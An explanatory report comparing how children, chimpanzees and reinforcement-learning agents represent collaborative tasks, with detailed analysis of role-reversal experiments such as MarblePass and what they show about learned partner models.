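# Egocentric and bird's-eye representations of shared tasks in reinforcement-learning agents

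## What does it mean to represent a shared task from one's own side or from above?

An agent that shares a task with another has an egocentric representation of the task if it has learned only what its own role requires. It has a bird's-eye representation if it has learned both roles and how they combine, in a form it can use from either role. The bird's-eye metaphor comes from developmental psychology, where Tomasello and Moll (2010), in *The Gap is Social*, applied it to people who understand a collaboration as a whole, including its shared goal and both roles. In *Differences in cognitive processes underlying the collaborative activities of children and chimpanzees*, Fletcher, Warneken and Tomasello (2012) found that children who had played one role of a joint game learned the other faster, whereas chimpanzees showed no reliable gain. Artificial agents that learn by trial and error could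 likewise form either kind of representation.

*The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) tests such agents on this question with a game called MarblePass. A fence divides a simulated room of square cells, and the two participants, a learning agent and a scripted program, can see over it but cannot cross it. The participant in role A pushes a marble to the right side of the room. The participant in role B then pushes it to a machine, and two apples appear, one on each side of the fence. The agent earns a reward for eating its apple, and the reward shrinks the longer it takes. An episode lasts at most 80 steps.

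An agent that only ever plays role B needs to know very little to get every apple. It can wait until the marble is within reach, go round to the side facing away from the machine, push the marble, walk to the apple and eat it. None of these steps refers to a partner or depends on how the marble came within reach. Kovač and colleagues built an "asocial" version of the game, with no partner and the marble already on the right side, where the same steps work without the waiting.

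An agent that represents the whole task also represents that the marble starts out of role B's reach, so another agent has to push first. It represents that this first push must leave the marble where role B can use it, that both pushes are needed to produce an apple, and that both apples come from the same event. These facts hold on either side of the fence. If the first agent is moved to the other side, it still represents that marbles roll when pushed, but not what this marble is for. The second agent already represents what has to happen and only needs to practise the moves. As long as their roles stay fixed, though, the two agents can earn exactly the same reward.

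### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program, called the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines the standard terms. The agent's policy is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation. A value function estimates how much reward the agent can expect from a given point on if it follows its policy. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies their weight by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

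A MarblePass agent sees only the seven-by-seven square of cells in front of it, so its current view may leave out things that matter, such as where the marble was a moment ago. For such cases, Amato defines policies over histories, where a history h is the sequence of the agent's own past actions and observations. Because histories grow with every step, practical agents compress them with a recurrent neural network, whose internal state carries over from one step to the next and changes with each new observation. In MarblePass agents, this state consists of 128 numbers. Anything such an agent represents about its partner must be stored in that changing state or in the network's fixed weights.

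The MarblePass agents learn by an actor-critic method, in which one part of the network chooses actions and another estimates values. In its simplest form the method turns on one quantity:

δ = r + γV(h′) − V(h)

Here r is the reward just received, V(h) is the estimated value before the action, and V(h′) is the estimate after it. A positive δ means the result was better than expected, and the update makes that action more likely after history h, while a negative δ makes it less likely. Knowledge about the partner affects learning only to the extent that it changes the agent's own actions, value estimates or rewards.

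### The decision problem for two agents

With two agents there are two sets of actions and two points of view to keep track of. The standard description has these parts:

- a set of states, where a state s is the full, true condition of the room;
- a set of actions for each agent, so that at each step the pair chooses a joint action ⟨a₁, a₂⟩;
- a transition function T(s, ⟨a₁, a₂⟩, s′), which gives the probability that the joint action turns state s into state s′;
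- a set of observations for each agent, with a function that gives the probability of each pair of observations;
- a reward function R(s, ⟨a₁, a₂⟩), which yields a single number that both agents share.

Adding a time limit or a discount factor gives a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the joint action. "Decentralised" means that each agent must choose its actions based only on its own history of actions and observations.

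That last condition makes the problem hard. If both agents could see the full state, Amato notes, one could work out the best joint action for every state and give each agent its half. With separate histories, this method no longer works, and the number of candidate solutions grows rapidly. If each agent has two actions, two possible observations and four steps, it can face 15 different observation histories, which allows 32,768 deterministic policies per agent and more than a billion pairs of policies.

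According to Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (MARL is multi-agent reinforcement learning), an agent would in principle need beliefs about both the state and the other agent's policy or history to act optimally in a shared task it can only partly observe. Computing these beliefs exactly is usually infeasible, so agents use recurrent memory as a substitute. Tessera and colleagues warn that agents can earn high rewards without learning the coordination the task was supposed to demand.

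MarblePass is a simpler relative of the Dec-POMDP. Only one participant learns, and its reward comes from its own apple, although the two participants' interests coincide because neither apple appears without both pushes. The scripted partner matters more. Suppose, for simplicity, that the partner follows a fixed policy π₂ that depends only on the current state. Then one can average over the partner's actions and write a new transition function for the learner by itself:

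T₁(s, a₁, s′) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · T(s, ⟨a₁, a₂⟩, s′), summed over all a₂

The left-hand side has no separate term for the partner, whose behaviour is now part of how the room behaves, like that of walls and rolling marbles. An agent that acts well under T₁ has solved its task without ever separating what the partner does (π₂) from what the world does (T). This purely egocentric solution becomes a problem when the roles switch, because T stays the same but the agent must now produce the partner's old behaviour itself.

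### Three meanings of "egocentric"

The word "egocentric" can refer to the frame of an agent's sensory input, to the content of what it learns, or to self-interest in its reward. An agent can be egocentric in one of these senses but not another, and only the content of what it learns is directly relevant to whether it understands both roles.

The frame is the easiest to define. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2019) defines egocentric input as giving the agent the position of everything relative to itself, so the whole scene rotates when the agent turns. With allocentric input, positions refer to a fixed frame, as in the view from a ceiling camera. Designers choose between the two for practical reasons. In the grid-world game described in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022), the artificial agents received an egocentric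 view because such views help them generalise. The human players received an allocentric view because people in pilot tests had found the shifting picture confusing. This difference in input alone does not show that the humans understood the game from above and the agents only from within.

Egocentric input can lead to representations that are not egocentric. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents that sensed only their own motion to reach a given point in simulated houses. The agents succeeded in about 95% of attempts in houses they had never entered, and almost never when the researchers took away their memory. The researchers could decode maps of the free space around the agents from the agents' internal state. When they transplanted the memory of an agent that had finished its route into a second agent, the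 second agent took shortcuts past the first one's detours. The example is imperfect because the software added up the motion readings into a position relative to the starting point, which gave the agents part of a fixed frame. But no reading showed where the walls were, so the agents had to build that knowledge themselves.

A selfish reward does not guarantee egocentric content either. Labash and colleagues trained a "subordinate" agent in a game modelled on experiments with chimpanzees. It gained 1,000 points for eating food that a dominant rival could not see, lost 1,000 for eating food the rival could see, and lost a tenth of a point for each step. This reward favoured only the subordinate, but to do well the agent had to combine the rival's position and heading with the food's position to work out whether the rival could see the food. Some subordinates had the ceiling-camera view, so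 their reward was egocentric but their input and the relevant knowledge were not.

The remaining case is egocentric content without the other two. If the role B agent in MarblePass had a ceiling camera and were rewarded for both apples, it could still learn only the short list. The only difference would be that its rule for when to stop waiting would refer to columns of the room instead of cells ahead. Neither a view from above nor a shared reward is enough to give an agent a bird's-eye representation. By design, the actual MarblePass agents have egocentric input and a reward for their own apple. Experiments must determine whether the content of what they learn is also egocentric.

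### What an agent might know about its partner

There are many levels between ignoring a partner and understanding the whole interaction. They can be arranged as a ladder, described here from the standpoint of an agent in role B.

1. **The partner's effect on the world.** The marble tends to turn up on the right after a while. The agent can use this regularity without distinguishing the partner from any other cause.

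2. **The partner's next action.** The other participant is now behind the marble and is about to push. This is the first rung that requires a model of the partner in the sense of Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, who define such a model as a function from the observed history of an interaction to a prediction about the other agent. The model can be very crude. In fictitious play, a procedure from early game theory, each player merely counts how often the other has made each move and treats those frequencies as the other's strategy.

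3. **The partner's goal or ability.** The other participant is after an apple, and it cannot cross the fence. Albrecht and Stone count goals, plans and general styles of play among the things a model may predict. Such knowledge carries over to situations in which the partner's past moves are no guide, such as a marble stuck in a corner. The subordinate in the food game has something of this sort, though a rule about angles and positions would be enough for its purposes.

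4. **The partner's role as something one could do oneself.** From over there, one would stand to the left of the marble and push right. A spectator can predict a tennis serve very well and still be unable to hit one, and an agent can likewise predict its partner's push without being able to turn that prediction into actions of its own.

5. **The fit of both roles.** The first push has to come before the second and has to leave the marble where the second can use it, and both serve to produce the apples. This is the interaction structure: who contributes what, in which order, towards which goal.

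The goal belongs on the top rung because without it there are no roles to fit together. Tomasello (2020), in *The role of roles in uniquely human cognition and sociality*, gives the example of a person who climbs a tree and accidentally knocks down apples, which somebody else picks up. These two people have no roles, but they would be a climber and a gatherer if they had set out to gather apples together, even if every movement were the same. For artificial agents, this means that a shared reward function does not establish that they have roles, because it is part of their training and they may or may not represent the goal it defines.

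Only the last two rungs together amount to a bird's-eye representation. Tomasello and Moll require that an individual understand the roles "in the same representational format", which rules out some agents that perform well. An agent trained separately in both roles might hold two unconnected policies and pick one according to which side of the fence it is on. It would play either role well, but it would have two egocentric solutions and no understanding of how one push sets up the other. An agent might also hold a correct description of the sequence but be unable to act on it from the side where it had never played.

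Research on animals often tests for something weaker than a bird's-eye view. *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) mentally represent collaboration?* (Warren, McEwen and colleagues, 2025) uses "co-representation" to mean that participants represent some aspect of a partner's intentions, goals or actions as well as their own task. An agent that only predicts its partner's next action could meet that standard, so evidence of co-representation is not enough to show a bird's-eye view. Joint success is even weaker evidence because, as Warren and colleagues point out, individuals might each attend only to their own role and work together incidentally. In MarblePass, both agents would eat if one pushed any marble it found to the right and the other pushed any marble that arrived into the machine.

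## How is the difference tested in children and chimpanzees?

A theory of human cooperation gives reason to expect that learning one role could help someone learn another. *Understanding and sharing intentions* (Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005) proposed that human cognition differs from that of other species mainly in the ability to take part in activities with shared goals and intentions. The paper called this ability shared intentionality and held that it requires both a special motivation to share psychological states and special forms of cognitive representation.

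In Tomasello's later version, a collaboration has two levels. The upper level is a joint goal. Each partner wants the two of them to do something together, and both know that they share this goal. The lower level consists of the individual roles, meaning what the pair expects each member to do to reach the goal. The joint goal fails if either role fails, so each partner has a reason to keep track of both. Tomasello holds that children do this by monitoring and simulating what the partner does. In his account, they also come to understand that the partners could trade places, and that the standards for a role apply to anyone who fills it. A child who has played role A in this way has already been working out role B, and so should switch to it more easily than an animal that pursues only its own goal and reacts to its partner much as it reacts to prey.

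It is hard to tell these two cases apart by watching. When chimpanzees hunt monkeys, one male usually gives chase while others cover the escape routes. The primatologist Christophe Boesch describes chasers, blockers and ambushers, which would be roles. Tomasello prefers a "lean" reading, in which each male is trying to catch the monkey himself, since the captor gets the most meat, and goes wherever his chances are best given where the others are. Other fieldworkers report that hunters switch between chasing, blocking and ambushing from minute to minute. This is compatible with the lean reading, because a hunter who considers only where the monkey will go next will sooner or later end up in every position. Experimenters therefore need to test whether time spent in one position makes the other easier to learn, not just whether an animal can fill both.

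### Switching roles

Infants begin to reverse roles early, at least in simple games. In *Role reversal imitation and language in typically developing infants*, Carpenter, Tomasello and Striano (2005) compared 12- and 18-month-olds on three kinds of reversal. In the first, the adult did something to her own body and the infant then did the same to his. In the second, she did something to the infant, who did it back to her. Many infants of both ages managed each of these. The third kind involved objects, and the 12-month-olds found it harder than the 18-month-olds did. In Tomasello's example of this kind, one person holds a toy steady while the other places things on it, and then they swap.

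Carpenter and colleagues found little sign of any of these reversals in children with autism. Among those children and among the 18-month-olds, more role reversal was associated with better scores on various measures of language. A link is plausible because speakers and listeners also switch roles in conversation, but the same correlation would appear if some children were more advanced in their development overall. All of these reversals were also imitations. An infant who copies an action she has just watched can translate another person's movement into her own, but she may not understand why the toy has to stay steady.

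The evidence on other primates is mixed. An early experiment seemed to show that chimpanzees can reverse roles. In *Comprehension of role reversal in chimpanzees* (1992), Povinelli, Nelson and Boysen paired each of four chimpanzees with a human. One partner could see where the food was but could not reach it, and the other could pull handles to bring food within reach but could not see which handle was correct. When the experimenters swapped the roles, three of the four chimpanzees did well almost at once. Rhesus monkeys showed no comparable transfer in a similar test by Povinelli and other colleagues, also in 1992.

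The chimpanzees may have succeeded for a simpler reason. An animal that already knows how to point at food and follow a pointing hand can play either role without having learned anything about one from the other. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* (Tomasello, 2022) reviews evidence that makes this plausible for one of the two roles. Captive chimpanzees direct people to food they want, but apes mostly fail to use a person's pointing to find hidden food unless the hand is very close to it. Prior skill therefore explains a switch to pointing better than a switch to pulling. In Tomasello's own work, three young chimpanzees raised by humans reversed neither actions on the body nor jobs around an object.

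Fletcher and colleagues controlled for prior skill by comparing groups. They used two tasks, each with two complementary roles, and paired children with children and chimpanzees with chimpanzees. According to Tomasello, some three-year-olds went straight into role B, while others had first played role A with a different partner. Any skill that children bring from home should help both groups equally, so a difference between the groups must come from something that happened during role A.

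Both species worked together successfully, which Fletcher and colleagues describe as the first experimental demonstration that chimpanzees can coordinate complementary roles. In the second task, neither species was good at waiting for the partner to get into position, although the children hesitated longer when the partner was absent. The clear difference between the species was that the children did better after switching roles. Fletcher and colleagues inferred from this that young children integrate both roles into a single "birds-eye-view" format.

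The negative result for chimpanzees is uncertain. Tomasello writes that chimpanzees learned nothing about role B from playing role A. According to Warren and colleagues, however, chimpanzees that had switched roles learned the action 50% faster than those that started with it, though the difference was not statistically significant. A gain that large would be important if it were real, and a small or variable sample could easily keep it from reaching significance. A significant gain in children and a non-significant gain in chimpanzees also do not, by themselves, show that the two species differ. Warren and colleagues also relay the objection that the actions in this task were rather complex, which may have made them hard for chimpanzees to learn from a partner.

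### Stopping in the middle

Role reversal mainly tests the lower level of the theory, because a child might know both jobs and still regard her partner as a tool for getting toys. In *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees*, Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006) tested whether young children form a joint goal by having an adult partner stop playing his part. A child who thinks of the activity as something the two are doing together should try to get him to rejoin.

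They tested sixteen children aged 18 months and sixteen aged 24 months on four tasks:

- In the elevator task, one person pushed up a cylinder and held it there while the other took a toy out of it. Transparent screens prevented anyone from doing both.
- In the tube task, two people had to pull at the same time on the ends of a tube 110 centimetres long.
- In the double-tube game, one person slid a block down one of two tubes and the other caught it in a tin can.
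- In the trampoline game, two people held opposite sides of a cloth ring and bounced a block on it.

On the third and fourth trials the adult stopped for 15 seconds, looked at the child and ignored whatever the child did. Warneken and colleagues ran similar tasks with three young chimpanzees, using food instead of toys and a familiar caretaker as the partner. They replaced the elevator with a trapdoor because lifting came more naturally to the chimpanzees than pushing. The table gives the average share of interruptions in which each behaviour took up most of the time.

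| Main behaviour during the interruption | Children, 18 months | Children, 24 months | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the task or played with the apparatus | 23% | 17% | 33% |
| Tried to do it alone | 29% | 22% | 54% |
| Waited, ready to continue | 26% | 22% | 13% |
| Tried to re-engage the partner | 22% | 38% | 0% |

These figures understate how much the children communicated because they include only the main behaviour. On average, the children pointed, spoke or pushed the apparatus towards the adult in about 60% of interruptions, and every child did so at least once. The chimpanzees never did, although the same three animals had asked people for help with containers they could not open. They had no interest in the trampoline. In the double-tube game, they caught the falling object (a bell in their version) with their hands and never used the can, which children in that role always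 used.

Warneken and colleagues tested only three chimpanzees, which contributed 22 interruptions, compared with 249 from the children. Tomasello found no role reversal in the same three animals, so the two negative results are not independent. Warneken and colleagues also could not reliably code where the chimpanzees were looking, so they may have missed subtler signals. The ten chimpanzees that Warren and colleagues tested two decades later did gesture to their human partner when a task broke down. They were more likely to gesture once they had run out of things to try alone, which suggests that asking for help was a last resort.

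The children's behaviour also has rival explanations. Warneken and colleagues reject imitation because a child who was only copying the adult's pushing would have no reason to wait for him or call him back. They also reject compliance, because children who were only going along with the adult's wishes would not take the initiative when he stopped. They could not rule out that children use the adult as a "social tool" and complain when it stops working. But they point out that 30 of the 32 children, after getting a toy out, tried at least once to put it back in, which would be odd if they only wanted the toy.

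Later studies tested the social-tool idea further by using games that a child could play alone. According to MacLean and Hare (2013), in *Spontaneous triadic engagement in bonobos*, children were just as likely to re-engage the adult in these games as in games that needed two players. Carpenter (2009), in *Just How Joint Is Joint Action in Infancy?*, describes another experiment, in which the adult either invited the child to play together or simply started playing alongside. Three-year-olds mostly waited for the adult or called her back if she had invited them, but otherwise mostly kept playing alone. Two-year-olds often waited or called her back in both conditions. Carpenter suggests that they may see any side-by-side play as joint, or may simply like company. The evidence for a joint goal is therefore good at age three, the younger of the ages Fletcher and colleagues tested, but more doubtful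 at the ages Warneken and colleagues tested.

Warneken and colleagues point out that even a child who used the adult as a tool would have to know that the task needs the adult's part as well as the child's own. Re-engagement is therefore decent evidence that children understand how the roles depend on each other, whatever their motives. It does not show that they could perform the adult's part.

### From faster learning to a view from above

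We can infer a bird's-eye view from the children's improvement at role B only if they improved because they had collaborated, and if what they learned was how the roles combine. They might have improved in at least three other ways.

The children might have learned role B by watching their partner, since a child in role A sits next to someone who performs role B repeatedly. Children are keen imitators. When a game has no obvious external goal, they copy even its arbitrary details, like the tin can, whereas chimpanzees tend to look for their own way to get a result. Imitation would then explain both the children's gain and the species difference. A child who had memorised the partner's movements would know what to do on the other side of the apparatus without necessarily having connected those movements with her own. Fletcher and colleagues' baseline group does not rule this out, because children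 in that group had neither played role A nor watched a partner in role B.

The children might also have learned about the task in general. After a session in role A, a child knows the room, the experimenter, what the apparatus does and what counts as success. The chimpanzees had the same opportunity to learn these things, but the species comparison is only a partial control because children may learn them faster. A better control would give some participants the same apparatus and rewards but no partner, as Kovač and colleagues' asocial version of MarblePass does for artificial agents.

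Of the three explanations for the children's gain, better instruction-following is the least convincing. Both groups of children could understand a request to play role B, so language alone cannot explain why one group did better. Language could still indirectly widen the gap between children and chimpanzees, who have to work out what the experimenters want, if hearing the point of the game explained helps a child learn more from her first role.

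Warren and colleagues compared a social condition with a non-social control in chimpanzees. A grape lay at the low end of a small see-saw. When the see-saw tipped, the grape rolled into a groove, and the chimpanzee could pull it in on a strip of paper. For five animals, a human experimenter tipped the see-saw by hand. For the other five, the experimenter used a hidden string to make a weighted lever fall on it. Then the help stopped, and the chimpanzees had access to the whole apparatus.

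If working with a partner had taught the chimpanzees the partner's job, the partnered group should have managed the missing step more often than the lever group, but overall it did not. The successful chimpanzees from the partnered group did reproduce the experimenter's action, while those from the lever group found other methods. Warren and colleagues caution that so few animals solved the problem that this contrast could be due to individual differences. Even if it is real, watching would explain it, since only the partnered chimpanzees had seen the job done by hand.

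Data from Warneken and colleagues are also relevant, although their study was not designed to test role reversal. In the elevator and double-tube tasks, each child played one role in the first session and the other role in the second, about three days later on average. Coordination was not significantly better in the second session, as it should have been if playing the first role had helped strongly. However, every child had watched two adults demonstrate both roles, and taking the toy out of the elevator was so easy that there was hardly any room to improve.

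A different challenge concerns where the ability comes from. The psychologist Alex Gillespie argues that children learn to hold several perspectives at once, and so gain a bird's-eye view, by playing different roles in the same game over time, as in hide-and-seek. Tomasello answers that the game Fletcher and colleagues used was new to the children, so they cannot have learned its roles by alternating. This is a good answer to the claim that children must have played both sides of that particular game, but a weaker one to the possibility that years of swapping roles in other games had taught them to pay attention to what the other player is doing. Captive chimpanzees probably have much less of that experience than three-year-olds.

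The children's gain is good evidence that they learned something about role B while playing role A. The speed of learning alone cannot show whether they learned it as a list of the partner's movements or as part of a single plan.

### The dispute over human uniqueness

Some critics object to the theory's starting point, a contrast between cooperative humans and competitive apes. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (2017) argues, in reply to Moll and Tomasello, that monkey and ape societies are also built on cooperation, above all as a defence against predators. The objection is fair but limited, because Tomasello does not deny that apes cooperate, only that they do so through joint goals. A troop can keep leopards away without any member representing the defence as a shared plan.

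Tomasello cites an experiment as evidence about joint goals. Two chimpanzees, each eating raisins, could get bananas if both left their raisins and went for the better food. They usually succeeded because one set off and the other followed. They succeeded less often when a barrier made it hard to see each other. The chimpanzees never called or gestured over the barrier before leaving their raisins, but children in the same situation often did.

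Another objection, made in *Emotional engagements predict and enhance social cognition in young chimpanzees* (2014), is that the concept of a shared mental state is useless for comparing species until researchers tie it to observable behaviour. The joint Simon task is one attempt to do this. In the version used in *To Merge or not* (Miss, Santharuban and colleagues, 2026), one sound means that the left drawer holds a reward and another means that the right drawer does. Either sound can come from either side. A participant in charge of both drawers makes more mistakes when the sound comes from the side opposite the correct drawer. The effect disappears when she has only one drawer and no partner, and returns when a partner takes charge of the other drawer. Since her own job is the same with or without the partner, the usual explanation is that she also represents the partner's job when they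 work together.

Miss and colleagues compared 30 children aged two to four with marmosets, capuchin monkeys and Tonkean macaques. The children showed the effect, but less strongly than the monkeys. Among the children, it was strongest in the youngest and did not depend on how well they understood other people's beliefs and desires. The researchers conclude that representing a partner's task may be an early default, and that the skill lies in knowing when to stop, because the partner's action is often the wrong one for oneself when roles are complementary. Children and marmosets were the most flexible in this respect.

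If that is right, humans are not the only species to represent a partner's task. The evidence from monkeys is disputed, however. In *The Joint Simon task is not joint for capuchin monkeys*, Martínez, Babb and colleagues (2024) found the familiar pattern in capuchins, but after examining the monkeys' responses more closely, they doubted that it reflected the partner's actions, and thought the same might be true of earlier monkey studies. Miss and colleagues did try to exclude some of the simpler explanations by including a condition in which the partner was present but could not reach a drawer.

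The dispute has limited bearing on the bird's-eye view, because the two jobs in the joint Simon task are mirror images and neither sets up the other, so there is no order or division of labour to understand. A monkey that hesitates because a sound was meant for its neighbour may well represent something about the neighbour's job. But researchers don't then move the monkey to the neighbour's side to test whether it has learned to do that job.

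## What happened when reinforcement-learning agents had to switch roles?

Researchers can move an agent to its partner's side of a game by changing a single setting. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2021) did this in *SocialAI*, two years before the MarblePass experiments, with a game called Help. A wall of lava runs down the middle of an eight-by-eight-cell room and separates the two participants. The Exiter, on the right, has to leave through one of two locked doors. The Helper, on the left, stands near two switches, each unlocking one door. Pressing both switches ends the episode without reward, so the participants have to agree on a door. They have 20 steps to get the Exiter out.

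The agents trained only as the Exiter, while a script played the Helper. The scripted Helper walks to the switch for whichever door is closer to the agent, looks at the agent, and presses the switch once the agent looks back. To succeed, an agent must go to a door, turn towards the Helper and leave. It can learn this without learning anything about switches, because from its side the door opens after it faces the Helper.

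The agents reached an almost perfect success rate as the Exiter in fewer than two million steps. After 30 million steps, Kovač and colleagues tested them as the Helper without further training. The script now played the Exiter, which goes to a door, waits for the agent to look at it and then tries to leave. The agents succeeded in only 12% of episodes, on average over 16 training runs. The success rate was 11% for agents that had earned a bonus for exploring and 15% for agents whose input left out everything about the partner.

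Kovač and colleagues report no significant difference between the agents that could see the partner and those that could not. (Their p-value, given as above 0.5, does not fit the rounded figures and may be a slip for 0.05.) They also found that the successes came from agents acting as if they were still the Exiter. The agents choose their actions partly at random, so they sometimes pressed a switch by accident. If the scripted Exiter uses both doors equally often, an agent that pressed a randomly chosen switch every time and looked at its partner would succeed about half the time. The trained agents did much worse, so they were not even guessing between the switches.

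Kovač and colleagues call these results unsurprising and conclude that the agent learns only its own perspective and does not understand that it shares a goal with its partner. The low scores do show that an agent can master one role and be nearly useless in the other. But the test was severe, because the agents had trained only with the view from the right side of the room and had never learned how to act on the view from the left. An agent could have stored much about what the Helper does and still have failed, just as a spectator can predict a tennis serve without ever having hit one. Fletcher and colleagues, by contrast, compared how well children learned a new role, and did not expect them to play it perfectly at the first attempt.

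### Choosing a fair comparison

In their 2023 study, Kovač and colleagues also measured how agents learned a new role. They first trained agents in role B of MarblePass, where the agent pushes the marble into the machine after the partner has passed it over. They then trained the same agents in role A and recorded how quickly their success rate rose. The first round of training is called pretraining, and continuing to train a network on a new task is called fine-tuning.

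To tell whether playing role B helped agents learn role A, we need to know how quickly they would have learned role A without it. Fletcher and colleagues compared children who had played the other role with children who had not. This is reasonable for three-year-olds, because even a child who is new to the game can already walk, push things and recognise a reward. A new neural network starts with random weights and has to learn that turning left changes what is in front of it, that marbles roll when pushed and that apples are worth eating. Agents from role B have already learned all of that, so they would beat a new network in role A even if they had learned nothing about their partner.

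Kovač and colleagues therefore compared the agents from role B with agents pretrained on the asocial version of MarblePass. Even without a partner, the asocial agents learn to move around, push a marble into the machine and eat the apple. If the agents from role B still learn role A faster, the advantage should come from having worked with a partner.

This is a subtraction, and writing it out shows what it assumes. Suppose that an agent's speed in learning role A depends on its general knowledge of the room (G), its knowledge of the partner's role (P) and the interference from habits that do not suit role A (I). If these simply add up, the difference between the role B group and the asocial group is

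speed(B) − speed(asocial) = (G_B − G_asocial) + P − (I_B − I_asocial)

The asocial group has no knowledge of the partner's role, so P appears only once. The comparison measures P correctly if both groups have the same general knowledge and their habits interfere equally. Real learning is unlikely to be simply additive, but the formula helps separate the possible errors.

The groups' general knowledge may not be quite equal. Agents in role B spend part of each episode waiting for the marble, so they get less practice pushing it in the same number of steps. But they have seen a partner and a marble on the far side of the fence, both of which are new to the asocial group when it starts role A. The appendix on this experiment lists the pretraining environments but not the length of pretraining, so it is unclear whether the groups were matched on steps, successes or neither. Habits are a bigger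 problem, because only agents in role B have to learn to hold back at the start.

### What the agents could see and how they learned

The agents had plenty of information about their partner. Their input described each of the 49 cells in front of them with a short code for the object's type, colour and other details. If the partner was in one of those cells, the code also included where the partner was looking and what it had done on the previous step. An agent facing its partner when the marble moved therefore received the partner's action as input, without having to infer it, while an agent facing the other way missed it.

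Kovač and colleagues described the partner's gaze and pointing in fully egocentric terms, as directions relative to the agent. They had used compass directions in pilot experiments but switched because they found egocentric directions more natural for studying social abilities.

The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method that limits how far one round of learning can change the policy. Let ρ be the probability that the new policy gives to an action, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. Let A be the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the agent expected. PPO adjusts the network to increase the average of

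min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is a small number. If an action turned out well, there is nothing more to gain in that round from making it likelier once ρ has passed 1 + ε. The agent's habits therefore change gradually, including habits that no longer serve it in a new role.

In MarblePass, the only reward comes at the very end, when the agent eats its apple. An agent that acts at random may take a long time to find it, so Kovač and colleagues added an exploration bonus for seeing new things:

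bonus = T · tanh( Σ C / (N(e) + 1)^M )

The sum runs over each distinct cell code e in view. N(e) is the number of times the agent has already seen that code in the current episode, and T, C and M are constants. A new code adds C to the sum, and a familiar one adds less. The tanh function keeps the bonus below T. In the 2021 Help study, Kovač and colleagues set M to 50, so seeing the same code a second time added almost nothing.

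As a side effect, the bonus slightly rewards an agent for watching its partner, because a partner that turns its head or performs a new action produces a new code. Training therefore gave agents some reason to look at their partner, but no reason to learn how to do its job.

### One task and seven tasks

Kovač and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment, with eight training runs in each group. In the "single" version, the agents trained only on MarblePass before moving to role A. In the "group" version, they also practised both roles of six other collaborative tasks. In one, one participant pulls a lever to open a door and the other goes through it to start a machine. In several others, one participant opens one of two coloured boxes and the other then has to use the object of the same colour.

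| Version | Role B group trained on | Asocial group trained on | Result in role A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | MarblePass role B | MarblePass without a partner | Asocial group learned slightly faster |
| Group | MarblePass role B, plus both roles of six other tasks | MarblePass without a partner, plus both roles of the same six tasks | No significant difference |

In the single version, the role B group was slightly slower, though it should have been faster if the agents had learned something useful about their partner's role. Kovač and colleagues infer that these agents learned nothing useful about role A and that training in role B made role A harder to learn.

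The group version tests whether experience with a variety of tasks helps. An agent that has played both roles in six tasks might treat every task as a pair of roles, and so start paying attention to what its partner does. Both groups had this experience, but only the role B group had seen a partner play role A of MarblePass. Only that group could have used a general understanding of roles to learn about role A in advance, and it gained no detectable advantage.

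Kovač and colleagues also conclude that the extra tasks reduced overfitting to role B, because the role B group was behind in the single version but not in the group version. This is plausible, since both groups had by then practised roles in which they had to act first. But, as with the children and chimpanzees, a significant result in one experiment and a non-significant one in the other do not show that the two differ. The extra practice may also have made role A so easy for both groups that neither had much room to do better.

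The caption to the learning curves contains a confusing mistake. Kovač and colleagues correctly write there that agents from role B do not master role A faster, but add that this implies "the RL agents do exhibit role reversal capabilities", which is the opposite of what they argue in the text. They apparently left out the word "not". The mistake is in both the version first posted in July 2023 and the revision from that November.

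### Did the agents get into the habit of waiting?

Kovač and colleagues attribute the slower learning to what the agents do at the start of an episode. In role B, an agent learns to wait for its partner. In the asocial version, it learns to push the marble right away, as it must in role A. So from the agent's point of view, the asocial version is more like role A than role B is. They conclude that the agent "finds the simplest way to solve the task" and does not represent the interaction from above.

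This is a natural explanation, but they did not test it, and it is less straightforward than it looks. The simplest policy for role B is to wait until the marble is within reach, then push it. In role A, the marble is within reach from the start, so an agent that had learned exactly this rule would go straight to it, like an agent from the asocial version, and would only have to learn where to push it.

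For waiting to carry over, the agents must have been using some other cue to decide when to move. Several cues would have worked equally well during training, because the marble always began on the partner's side and always arrived after the partner had pushed it. They stop agreeing as soon as the agent changes sides:

| What the agent waits for in role B | What it would do at first in role A |
|---|---|
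| The marble is on its own side of the fence | Push at once |
| A certain number of steps has passed | Wait for a while, then push |
| The marble is near the machine | Keep waiting, since the marble starts far from the machine |
| The partner has pushed the marble | Keep waiting, since the partner is now waiting for the agent |

Only the last three would slow the agent down, and they differ in whether the agent has to take its partner into account. An agent that counts steps or watches the distance between the marble and the machine can ignore its partner. An agent that waits for its partner to push has to recognise that action. This puts it on or near the second rung of the ladder from the beginning of this report, and it gets stuck because it relies on that recognition. The slower learning is therefore compatible with the agent having learned something about its partner that it could not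 use in the new role.

Role A also requires some waiting, because after the agent passes the marble, no apple appears until its partner pushes the marble into the machine. Agents from the asocial version have never experienced this delay, since their own push always produced the apple directly. If agents from role B had learned to be patient in general, this would hurt them before they passed the marble but might do no harm afterward.

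A simpler explanation is that agents in role B got less practice. If both groups trained for the same number of steps, the asocial group would have pushed more marbles and eaten more apples, because it never had to wait for one to arrive. The asocial group could then be slightly better at handling marbles, and slightly faster in role A, even if both groups had the same habits.

Success rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. It would help to know how many steps passed before the agents first touched the marble in role A. If the waiting hypothesis is correct, agents from role B should start later, and the gap between the groups should close as this delay disappears. If they merely had less practice, they should start just as soon but push the marble less accurately.

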